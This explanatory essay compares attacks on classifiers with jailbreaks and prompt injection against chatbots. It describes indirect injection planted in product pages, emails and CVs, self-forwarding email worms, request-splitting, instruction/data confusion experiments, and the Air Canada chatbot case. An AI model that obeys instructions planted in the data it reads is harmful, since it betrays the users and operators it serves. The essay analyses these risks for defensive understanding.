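# Generative chatbots and their attackers: the risks of freeform input and output

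## Classifiers, chatbots and what it means to attack them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. A generative chatbot is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. It composes a reply to anything a user types. People have been attacking classifiers for more than twenty years, but attacks on chatbots became popular only in late 2022. People disagree about whether the chatbot attacks pose a new kind of risk or the same risk with a larger audience.

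### A spam filter and a shop's chatbot

A mail provider's spam filter takes a message as input and outputs one of two labels, spam or legitimate. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review of the field, reports that early filters read the header and the body. The simplest filters that learn from examples give each word a weight during training, positive if the word appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and labels it spam if the total passes a threshold. In a made-up example where "prize" has a weight of 3, "claim" has a weight of 2 and the threshold is 4, a message containing both words scores 5 and goes to the junk folder.

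A spam filter can fail by letting a scam through to the inbox or by sending a job offer to the junk folder. Either way, it has only mislabeled a message that someone else wrote.

A shop can build a support chatbot for its website on a general language model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models ought to behave, gives such a chatbot as an example of what outside businesses build. The product involves three parties: the *developer*, who trains the model; the *operator*, here the shop, which deploys it; and the *user*, who opens the chat window. OpenAI instead uses "developer" for the business that builds on the model. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls that business the operator.

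The shop writes a *system prompt*, which the software places before the customer's message. It contains instructions in ordinary language, such as to answer questions about orders and returns, be polite, and say nothing about competitors. The model receives both texts, with marks showing who wrote each, and composes its reply a word or a piece of a word at a time. OpenAI trains its models to rank these sources, so that OpenAI's rules override those of the operator (here, the shop), and the operator's override the user's. But the models learn this ranking from training and aren't guaranteed to follow it every time. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document that sets out the ranking.

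The bot can output any text, though most of it will be about parcels, so nobody can list every possible failure. It may give a customer the wrong deadline for a refund, insult them, or reveal the shop's confidential instructions. *Risk Management for AI Chatbots* (McCallum, 2023), an article for companies thinking of releasing a chatbot, mentions a recipe for napalm as another example. Unlike the other failures, the wrong refund deadline is an ordinary error that needs no attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not cover such errors.

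Classifiers and chatbots overlap. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models also perform classification tasks, such as judging whether a text is favourable or hostile. If the shop's software let through only the words "spam" or "not spam" and discarded everything else, the same language model would be a classifier to anyone outside. The difference therefore lies in what the interface accepts and passes on, and only partly in the model. Some operators also put classifiers around a chatbot to screen its input and output, and an attacker may then have to get past both the classifiers and the chatbot.

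### The vocabulary of attack

An *attacker* is anyone who deliberately tries to make a system do what its developer or operator forbids, whatever their motive. This includes both a swindler and a bored student who wants a shop's chatbot to swear.

A system's *attack surface* is all the ways an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. For the spam filter, it consists of an email's header, body and any attachments, plus users' junk reports if the filter keeps learning from them. The shop's bot has its chat window, and every further connection enlarges its attack surface. Anyone who can post a product review can influence a bot that reads reviews, and a bot that can look up orders has information worth extracting.

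A *threat model* states who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on classifiers, builds its threat model from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A spammer's goal, for example, is to get an advertisement into the inbox, because spammers want the attention of email users, according to *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on the problem. The spammer knows that some text classifier filters the messages but doesn't know its weights. The spammer can change the wording of the message, as long as a person can still read the advertisement.

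In the same exercise for the shop's bot, the attacker's goal is the hard part to specify. The attacker is a customer with no inside knowledge who can send message after message, but they could want nearly anything. Vassilev and colleagues sort the goals of attackers against classifiers into disrupting the service, forcing wrong outputs and extracting private information. They apply all three to generative systems and add a fourth, *misuse enablement*, which means getting round the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use, such as limits on harmful output.

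An *evasion attack* is an altered input that a classifier mislabels. In the worked example above, a spammer who misspells "prize" lowers the score by 3 points to 2, and the message passes. The spammer can also get the message through by adding words that are common in ordinary mail, which have negative weights. Biggio and Roli describe spammers doing both.

A chatbot's *refusal* is a reply that it will not do what the user asked. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user wants help making a bomb, the model should put its hard safety rules first. If a user asks the model to "roast" them, it should generally oblige, despite a lower-ranking rule against being abusive. The model should therefore refuse only when a request conflicts with a rule that the user cannot override, not just because the request is unpleasant.

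A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a chatbot to produce output its rules forbid. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but then explain it when the user repeats the request under a pretext.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow the text's author against the instructions of the operator or the user. For example, a seller might hide a sentence in a product description that tells the shop's bot to recommend this product over all others. When a customer asks for a comparison, the bot reads the description and recommends the seller's product. The customer is the victim of the attack. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so someone who controls only the data can insert instructions into it.

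The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, and their usage has shifted. If a customer persuades the shop's bot to ignore its instructions and write a history essay, the message is both a jailbreak, because it breaks the operator's rules, and a prompt injection, because it overrides the operator's authority. In 2023, McCallum used "prompt injection" for getting a bot to say nasty things or give out the napalm recipe, which most people would now call jailbreaking.

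*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults, usually so that somebody can fix them. The shop might ask its own staff to spend a week trying to make the bot misbehave before customers use it. The name comes from war games, in which the red team plays the enemy. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) applies the term more loosely to people who probe language models and share the results, whether or not anyone has hired them. A red teamer and a hostile attacker may type the same message, so the operator cannot tell from the text alone which of them sent it.

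### From spam to chatbots

Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known work on evasion to 1988, but the practical history begins with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear filter and leave the message readable. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside attached images in 2005. Defenders responded with software that reads text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images. In 2013 two research groups independently published a method for computing the alteration that would mislead a classifier, and one of them showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Research on such attacks grew enormously afterwards. Microsoft launched and withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, in 2016. After OpenAI released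 ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, users filled Twitter and Reddit with screenshots of jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues report that whenever a major company released a new language model, people exposed its failures within hours.

### The argument that chatbots are different

McCallum argued that chatbots bring risks beyond those of other AI models because their input and output are freeform, and that people who are bored, mischievous or seeking fame will try to break them. Stated in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

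1. Freeform input leaves the attacker unbounded. Any text is a permitted message, so the designer cannot mark off in advance the messages that might be attacks.
2. Freeform output puts the harm in the reply itself. A classifier under attack returns a wrong label, whereas a chatbot under attack may write the harmful thing.
3. Plain language makes an attempt nearly free. Anyone who can type a sentence can try.
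4. A cheap attempt with a visible, quotable result rewards curiosity, mischief and the wish for a reputation, as well as greed.
5. So chatbots face risks and attackers that classifiers do not.

The first two premises are about the system. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend something close to both. They argue that research on classifiers had clear targets, because the attacker wanted a wrong label and, in the standard image problem, could change each pixel only a little. With language models, researchers almost always let the attacker send anything, and success depends on whether a reply is harmful, which has no formal definition. The spam filter is an awkward case for premise 1 because it is a classifier, yet an email is freeform text too. The spammer had to keep the advertisement legible, but that limit came from the spammer's own purpose, not from the filter's design.

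Premises 3 and 4 are about people, and they depend on premise 2 more than the numbering suggests. Inie and colleagues contrast the technical skill needed to alter an image with the ease of typing to a chatbot. But they also grant that disguising words to get past a spam filter never took much knowledge, though it had little impact. Ease alone therefore cannot explain why people attack chatbots. The attempt also has to produce something worth having or showing to others, and a wrongly labelled email is not much to show. Biggio and Roli attribute the spread of malware and phishing largely to an underground economy in which attacks readily make money. Inie and colleagues, who interviewed 28 people in the winter of 2022–23, heard mostly about curiosity and fun. But they began with the people most active in public discussion of jailbreaks and asked them to suggest others, a method unlikely to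 reach many criminals.

McCallum also offers the simpler explanation that other AI models had given less trouble because most of them dealt only with trusted internal systems or sat behind software that limited what could reach them. That may well be true of a model that forecasts a shop's stock, but not of a spam filter, which has taken input written by hostile strangers from the start. This makes the filter a harder test for the argument than most classifiers would be.

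The conclusion also claims both that chatbots attract new attackers and that they carry new dangers, and either claim could be true without the other. Chatbots might attract new attackers who do little damage, or they might carry new dangers that only familiar kinds of criminals exploit.

The opposing view is that all of this is old adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on systems that learn from data) with a new audience. Its supporters can point out that spammers were rewording messages to get past filters two decades ago, and that Biggio and Roli had already observed researchers rediscovering known attacks in 2017. They can also cite Vassilev and colleagues, who compare the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that puts database commands into input that should hold only data.

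## Freeform input: why the possible attacks have no clear bound

Attacks on chatbots have no clear bound compared with those studied in research on image classifiers, where most researchers let the attacker change a picture only slightly. They defined this limit mathematically, but chatbot researchers have no equally meaningful limit.

### Staying close to a photograph

Take a photograph x whose correct label y is "cat". A computer stores it as a long list of numbers from 0 to 255, each giving the strength of red, green or blue at one point. The attacker adds a second list, δ, which nudges each number up or down. A classifier f is robust at x if

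f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a *norm*, a rule for measuring the size of a change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the norm that researchers use most, the size of a change is the largest shift in any single number. They usually rescale the numbers from 0–255 to 0–1, so an ε of 8/255 means that no number may move by more than 8 steps on the original scale. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, a change that a person would hardly notice. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust classifiers lose, counts 98 models on a public leaderboard designed for the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures. For the larger photographs in the ImageNet collection, the leaderboard's limit is 4/255.

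To score a classifier, a researcher takes a set of test photographs, searches within the limit for the δ that pushes the classifier furthest towards an error, and reports how often an error results. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty papers followed these rules. The search can miss the worst δ, which makes the classifier look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported.

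The limit is a rough substitute for the requirement that the picture still show a cat, which nobody could write as a formula. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person but changes many of the pixel values a lot, and two pictures at the same measured distance from an original can differ greatly in how much they resemble it. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a classifier to be secure, but not sufficient.

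### A condition with no starting point

For a chatbot g, the corresponding condition is

g(z) is not in H, for every input z,

where H is the set of harmful replies. Nobody has drawn the edge of H precisely, but suppose for now that someone had. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. A more careful version of the condition would demand that the probability of a reply in H stay below some tiny figure for every z. Either way, the words "for every" make it a hard condition to meet. A model that gives a harmful reply once in a million ordinary conversations may still give one nearly every time to a message that an attacker has chosen for the purpose.

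Rando and colleagues describe the change as a shift from input-dependent to input-independent constraints. For the classifier, the photograph x determines the right answer. If the attacker swaps the cat for a dog and the classifier answers "dog", it has made no mistake. The rules have to keep the attacker near x, because far from x the label "cat" may no longer be correct. For the chatbot, what the model must not produce does not depend on the input. Instructions for building a bomb belong to H whether the user asked for them outright, asked in Portuguese, or spent an hour talking about something else first. The rules have no x to keep the attacker near, so researchers let the attacker send any text.

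The independence isn't complete, though. Suppose a user types out a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it. The reply is in H, but the user has gained nothing. Rando and colleagues call such an attack trivial and add that researchers have no agreed standard for which inputs count as valid or new attacks. An operator's rules also change H. A remark about a competitor's prices breaks the rules of the shop's chatbot from the previous section but is acceptable from a price-comparison service. H then depends on the system prompt, but still not on anything the attacker writes.

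### Counting the possible inputs

There are far more possible small photographs than possible prompts of several hundred words, which suggests that text is not unbounded because of the number of possible texts. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3), each with 256 possible values. That makes 256^150,528 possible photographs, or about 10^362,500. Language models break text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens can take 100,000^1,000 forms, or 10^5,000. A prompt would need about 72,500 tokens, the length of a short novel, to have as many possible forms as the photograph.

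An attacker who obeys the classical limit still has more options than someone writing that 1,000-token prompt. With ε at 4/255, each of the image's 150,528 numbers can take at most nine values (the original, four steps up and four steps down), which allows up to about 10^143,600 versions of a single photograph. So "unbounded" can't mean that freeform input gives the attacker more options.

The limit confines all the permitted versions of x to a small box around it, and all of them are supposed to have the same correct label. An attacker can search the box in small steps, working out which way to nudge each number to increase the classifier's error. A defender can sometimes prove that the classifier answers correctly everywhere within a given distance of x, without checking the versions one by one. Rando and colleagues say the old rules made such *certified* defences possible. They see little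 hope of defences built on such principles for language models, because researchers typically have no formal definition of the attacker's goal and struggle to bound the attacks.

### Why distance doesn't work for text

A similar limit for text, such as letting the attacker change at most three words in a sentence, would be artificial, because the number of changed words tracks meaning even less well than pixel values track appearance. Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its meaning, and translating a request into Finnish can replace every word without changing what is requested. Rando and colleagues mention limiting jailbreaks to bounded changes in a sentence, and note that the field has largely avoided such exercises.

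Readable prompts also vary far more in kind than pictures of cats do. Nearly all of the 10^362,500 possible photographs look like television static, and nearly all of the 10^5,000 possible prompts are gibberish, but the readable prompts include requests, stories, legal arguments, computer programs and accounts of why the writer needs to know something. A general-purpose chatbot has to respond sensibly to all of these, so its designer can't rule out whole kinds of text the way the designer of a cat classifier could rule out anything that isn't a photograph.

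In a conversation, the model receives the whole exchange so far before each reply, including its own earlier answers. By the user's tenth message, the input contains ten user messages and nine replies that the user helped to shape. Each message may look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss an attack spread across several.

Tests of chatbot safety cover only a small part of the possible input. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that the usual test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, mostly short single messages in English with a repetitive structure. Real users may write in any language and continue for many turns. Beyer and colleagues cite research indicating that safety training in one language doesn't reliably carry over to others, and signs that models become less robust over several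 turns. They also calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. That range applies only to new prompts of the same kind as the 150, and an attacker is free to use other kinds.

### Attackers who never had a limit

So far, chatbots have been compared with a laboratory exercise whose rules real attackers on classifiers never followed. Gilmer and colleagues made this point in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. They grouped attackers by the inputs each may submit. Under the tightest restriction, the attacker starts from a given input and may make only changes that no person could detect. Under looser ones, the attacker has to preserve the content of the original, include some particular content, or merely avoid looking suspicious. The least restricted attacker can submit anything.

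Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real cases. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything. The researchers found no convincing case for undetectable changes, which come closest to the standard rules. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign altered too subtly for people to notice, which would confuse a self-driving car, but they pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

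Spammers, already an awkward case for the argument's first premise, fall under the rule about particular content because they have no original to stay close to and only need to deliver the advertisement. Anyone who thinks chatbot attacks are familiar can fairly say that the premise describes nothing new.

This objection is right that freeform input doesn't separate chatbots from spam filters, and the phone thief shows that attackers have a free choice of input against some image classifiers too. The premise holds only in a narrower form. A spammer has to put the advertisement in the message because the victim will read it, so the filter can look for whatever the spammer can't leave out, such as a link or the name of a product. A jailbreaker wants the harmful material to appear in the model's reply. The jailbreaker's messages have to steer the model towards the subject but needn't contain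 any of that material, so a defender who examines only the input has much less to look for.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) set out to remove the limit for classifiers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They proposed a contest in which a model labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or gives no answer. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture. A single confident mistake would break the defence, and the first defence to last 90 days would win a large prize. To rule out models that never answer, the contest required correct answers on at least 80 percent of a set of ordinary pictures.

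Removing the limit made the contest much more work to judge, because without a labelled photograph to start from, only people can determine the correct answer. An attack would count only if the model called a picture a bicycle and every member of a human panel agreed that it plainly showed a bird, or the reverse. Brown and colleagues capped submissions at ten a day per team because people had to look at each one. As with a jailbreak, the attacker can submit anything and someone has to exercise judgement afterwards. But the contest's judges decide what the input shows, while the judge of a jailbreak decides whether the reply is harmful.

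Rando and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that attacks on chatbots may look unmanageable because researchers have moved from toy problems to real attackers. They concede that this change may not mean the problems have become fundamentally harder. But they reply that well-defined problems let researchers compare results and measure progress, and that even the old toy problems remain largely unsolved after a decade of work.

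The reply is a good argument about how to do research, but the objection is stronger on whether chatbots carry new risks. Part of the jump from bounded to unbounded attackers happened only in research papers, because real spammers and pirates had always sent whatever they liked.

### One stream of text

The second feature of text input is that a chatbot receives its instructions in the same form as everything else. A traditional spam filter does differ here. Training fixes its weights, and an email can only raise or lower its own score, not give the filter orders. When a customer asks the shop's bot to compare two kettles, the software gathers the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the two product pages, and passes them to the model as one sequence of tokens. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of ways to detect injected instructions, the same layers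 of the model process all of it, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

The software does mark who wrote which part, but the marks are only more text in the sequence. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why the model isn't bound to respect them. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "you" gets the same list in the shop's instructions as in a stranger's product review. The model then repeatedly updates the numbers at each position by adding up contributions from other positions, each with its own weight. Simplified, the update is

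new value = sum of weighted contributions from trusted text + sum of weighted contributions from untrusted text.

After the model adds the two sums, nothing keeps them separate. The product pages need some weight for the bot to compare the kettles, but then they also enter the computation that determines whether the bot refuses a request or sends an email.

Models mix up instructions and data even when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) asked a small model to summarise some emails and told it never to act on requests inside them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a confirmation, and the model issued the command to send one.

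Zverev and colleagues also devised a way to measure the problem. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x, and run the model twice, once with x among the instructions and once with x inside the data. The *separation score* is the average difference between the two sets of replies:

separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ),

where D measures how much two distributions of replies differ. A model that simply glued instructions and data together would score zero, because the position of x would make no difference.

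Since nobody can compute D directly for a commercial chatbot, the researchers look for a telltale word in its replies. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the extra request asks what a group of crows is called. If that question is in the data and the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the question when it should only have judged its tone. Suppose "murder" appears 100 times when the question is in the instructions, and in 60 of those cases it also appears when the question is in the data. The separation score is then 40 percent. Across 9,160 such items, every model tested fell well short of good separation. Rewording the instructions or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. Those models are more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

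More recent evidence comes from *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026), which gave 20 models an editing request, then the passage to edit, then a casual remark from the user on the next line. The remark asked for nothing and didn't belong in the edited text. Every model sometimes included it anyway, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 percent. In one case, the user's comment about having barely slept became an opening clause about a sleepless night in a technical question. An extra blank line before the remark didn't significantly help any model, but markers around the passage helped 19 of the 20. The table shows how often three frontier models included the remark.

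| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the passage | Markers and an instruction to ignore text outside them | Remark that suits the passage, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |

The results in the last column, for remarks such as a programmer's comment typed after a piece of code, suggest that the models partly infer where a text ends from what it is about. If so, an attacker could exploit this by writing text that resembles its surroundings. But the experiment doesn't test security. The model mistakes the user's own words for material to edit, which is the reverse of an injection, and the remarks contain no instruction to obey. Also, nobody was trying to defeat the markers in the tests that produced the zeros in the third column.

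### Instructions from a third party

The seller from the previous section, who plants a recommendation in a product description, exploits the same weakness deliberately, without having to open the chat window. An attacker can plant an instruction in any web page or email that a chatbot is likely to read, possibly hidden from human readers. When somebody else asks an ordinary question, the software fetches the page and adds its text to the sequence. If the model takes the planted sentence for an instruction, it may give the user a slanted answer. If it can also operate other software, it may send the user's private data to the attacker.

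Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this *indirect prompt injection*. They write that people had until then assumed that a chatbot's attacker was the person typing to it. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built for the purpose. Their list of possible harms includes fraud, data theft and a kind of computer worm, in which an email instructs the assistant reading it to forward it to others.

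Planting an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events. Still, the attack expands the group of people who can supply input to include anyone whose writing the software might fetch or a user might paste in. Greshake and colleagues also observed that some systems applied their input filters to what the user typed but not to fetched pages.

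An injection can work even when the model's output is as limited as a classifier's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Even if the model can output only a pass or a fail, the candidate still gets an interview. The same could happen to a spam filter built on a language model, because it would receive its instructions and the suspicious email in one stream. Limiting the output limits what an attacker can gain, but it doesn't fix this weakness in the input.

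Prompt injection also fits poorly with the input-independent condition. Sending an email is a breach if a web page asked for it rather than the user, so the action doesn't belong to any fixed set H. The condition therefore has to include the input again, specifically who wrote each part of it. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often clear, which helps testers because it is easier to check whether an email was sent than whether a reply is harmful. However, the attacker's text is still as unlimited as in a jailbreak.

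Pant and colleagues propose a condition that reintroduces a reference input. They argue that if two untrusted texts mean the same thing, the model should make the same decisions about refusing, using tools and storing information. The condition replaces "within distance ε of x" with "means the same as x". The chatbot can still refuse a harmful question and answer a harmless one, but the wording or encoding alone must not change its decision. Applying the condition requires someone to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which no norm can measure.

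### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly built website inserts whatever a visitor types into a line of SQL. If the form asks for a surname, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL that adds their own command, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*, in which the site gives the database the command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a name to look up, never as part of the command.

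Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection because the two resemble each other. David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison dangerous because it makes people expect a similar fix. A database can handle commands and values separately, and a parameterised query uses that separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, imposes a distinction on a system that doesn't have one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

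He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The number of possible instructions matters mainly because the model doesn't keep data apart from instructions. If there were only a few, a filter could make up for this by removing them from the data.

David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy. If a language model is always open to confusion, its operator has to limit what it can do when confused, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools while it processes email from strangers.

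Whether the confusion really is inherent remains open. Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that no model of the usual design can rule it out. Suppose that an observer sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The best possible observer will be wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of state are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the observer errs once in a hundred guesses. The formula is a standard result. The claim depends on the two kinds of state always overlapping, and for the later stages of processing, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume this without proving it. Even if the assumption holds, a guarantee of zero errors is a great deal to ask, and errors that nobody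 can eliminate might still be rare.

Their result also does not cover models that keep the two kinds of text apart by construction, or systems in which a separate program authorises every action. Researchers are working on both. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training models to read marked blocks of data without following instructions inside them, and *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building the source of each piece of text into the model's architecture. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several more approaches, and treats today's markers and role labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

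A strict boundary between instructions and data would also make chatbots less useful, a problem databases don't have. The programmer of a web form knows in advance that a surname is never a command. But a chatbot's user may paste in a recipe and ask for help following it, or attach a form and ask the bot to fill it in as the form directs. The user then wants the bot to take instructions from the data. Developers built chatbots to follow instructions wherever they occur, and Zverev and colleagues attribute the lack of separation partly to this.

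Prompt injection is an old kind of flaw, and earlier flaws of this kind have been brought under control. David C recalls that SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years, peaked around 2010 and is now rare. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a computer mistakes data in its memory for code, and which took roughly three decades of added defences to contain. But operators are already connecting chatbots to email and company files, and they don't yet have an equivalent of the parameterised query.

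### Whether forbidding is easier than labelling

The input-independent condition may even make defence easier. Rando and colleagues report the argument that a classifier has the harder task because it must give the right answer for every input, labelling guacamole as guacamole and never labelling a cat that way. A chatbot only needs to avoid certain replies, whatever the context. It can do this perfectly by refusing every request, whereas a classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong about every dog.

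Nobody would use the model that always refuses. A useful chatbot has to explain how to stab a balloon to make it pop, a question that Beyer and colleagues cite from a test for excessive refusals. It also has to decline some questions that look much like that one. Once the condition includes usefulness, the right reply again depends on the input, so the chatbot also has a labelling problem, with far more kinds of input than cats and dogs.

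Rando and colleagues argue instead that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can break a harmful request into innocent questions. Each reply then lies outside H, although together they amount to something inside it. To rule this out, H would have to contain combinations of replies as well as single ones, but a user could still spread the questions over several conversations or chatbots.

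The argument is right that if a program could recognise every reply in H, an operator could ignore the input and check each reply before sending it. For jailbreaks, it would then no longer matter that the possible messages have no bound. How much protection such a check can give depends on whether anyone can say which replies are harmful.

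## Freeform output: why the reply itself can be the harm

A chatbot's possible replies include insults, instructions for crimes and false accusations against real people. To screen for these, an operator has to know what to look for. The operator of a classifier can list every possible output in advance and decide what to do about each, but a chatbot has too many possible replies for anyone to list.

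### Counting the outputs

A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two options. A system with n possible outputs conveys at most log₂ n bits per output, so a spam filter's decision carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10. A chatbot that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to about 16.6 bits per token, or about 5,000 bits in a 300-token reply.

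That figure is an upper bound, since most possible replies, like most possible prompts, are gibberish. But even if only four tokens could sensibly come next at each point, the reply would carry 2 bits per token, or 600 bits in all, and there would still be about 10^180 possible replies.

A spam filter can make two kinds of error, and a classifier with 1,000 labels can make 999,000, because it can mistake each label for any of the other 999. A computer can store the full list, and a designer can review it in groups, decide which mistakes matter most and delete a label that causes trouble. A chatbot has too many possible replies to list, so its designer can only describe kinds of bad reply and hope the descriptions cover the ones the model writes.

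The number of bits in an output doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A program can print 5,000 bits of random digits without hurting anyone, while a single wrong bit from a tumour detector can lead to a death. Even a one-word reply from a chatbot can do harm. If a user asks whether a named neighbour has been to prison and the chatbot answers "yes", it has made an accusation, because the question supplied the rest of the claim. A spam filter's "yes" only answers the question its designer chose, but a chatbot's users choose their own questions, so limiting the length of its replies would not make its possible errors easy to list.

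### What a reply can do

Offensive text can hurt the person who reads it. Kentucky is suing Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over child safety. According to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, the state alleges that one chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and encouraged them to stop eating. It isn't clear whether anyone deliberately provoked the chatbots in the chats that Kentucky cites.

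When a reply helps with a crime, the victims may never see the conversation. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the amended suits as well (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The defence points to a real difficulty, because the same fact can help a hunter and a murderer, and the text of a reply may not show which of them asked for it.

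A reply can also leak private data or the operator's confidential instructions. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted one person's name, email address, phone number and postal address from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that had memorised them from its training text. Classifiers can leak information about their training data too, but much more slowly. A chatbot can print a ten-digit phone number in one line, but an attacker would need at least 34 answers from a spam filter to learn it, because the number contains just over 33 bits of information and each answer reveals at most one.

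A chatbot's false statement about a real person can harm them even if they have never used it, and a promise the chatbot makes in a company's name can cost the company or its customer money. The court cases below involve both kinds of harm.

Finally, other software may act on the output before anyone reads it. In Zverev and colleagues' test, software could have carried out the unrequested command to send an email. When software acts on a label, for example by moving a message to the junk folder, the designer has already chosen the action for each label, whereas a chatbot with access to email writes the message and picks the recipient. If a website inserts a chatbot's reply into a page without checking it, any code in the reply may run in the visitor's browser.

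### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A chatbot can make a costly promice without anyone attacking it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the promise concerned bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page on the airline's site, which said that the policy did not cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative quoted a fare of about $380 (Canadian) each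 way. There was no evidence that the representative mentioned applying afterwards.

Moffatt bought the outward ticket that day for $794.98 and the return ticket five days later for $845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept.

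Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule on the linked page. It relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't give the tribunal a copy. It also argued that it couldn't be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong, and had lost money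 as a result. These findings established *negligent misrepresentation*.

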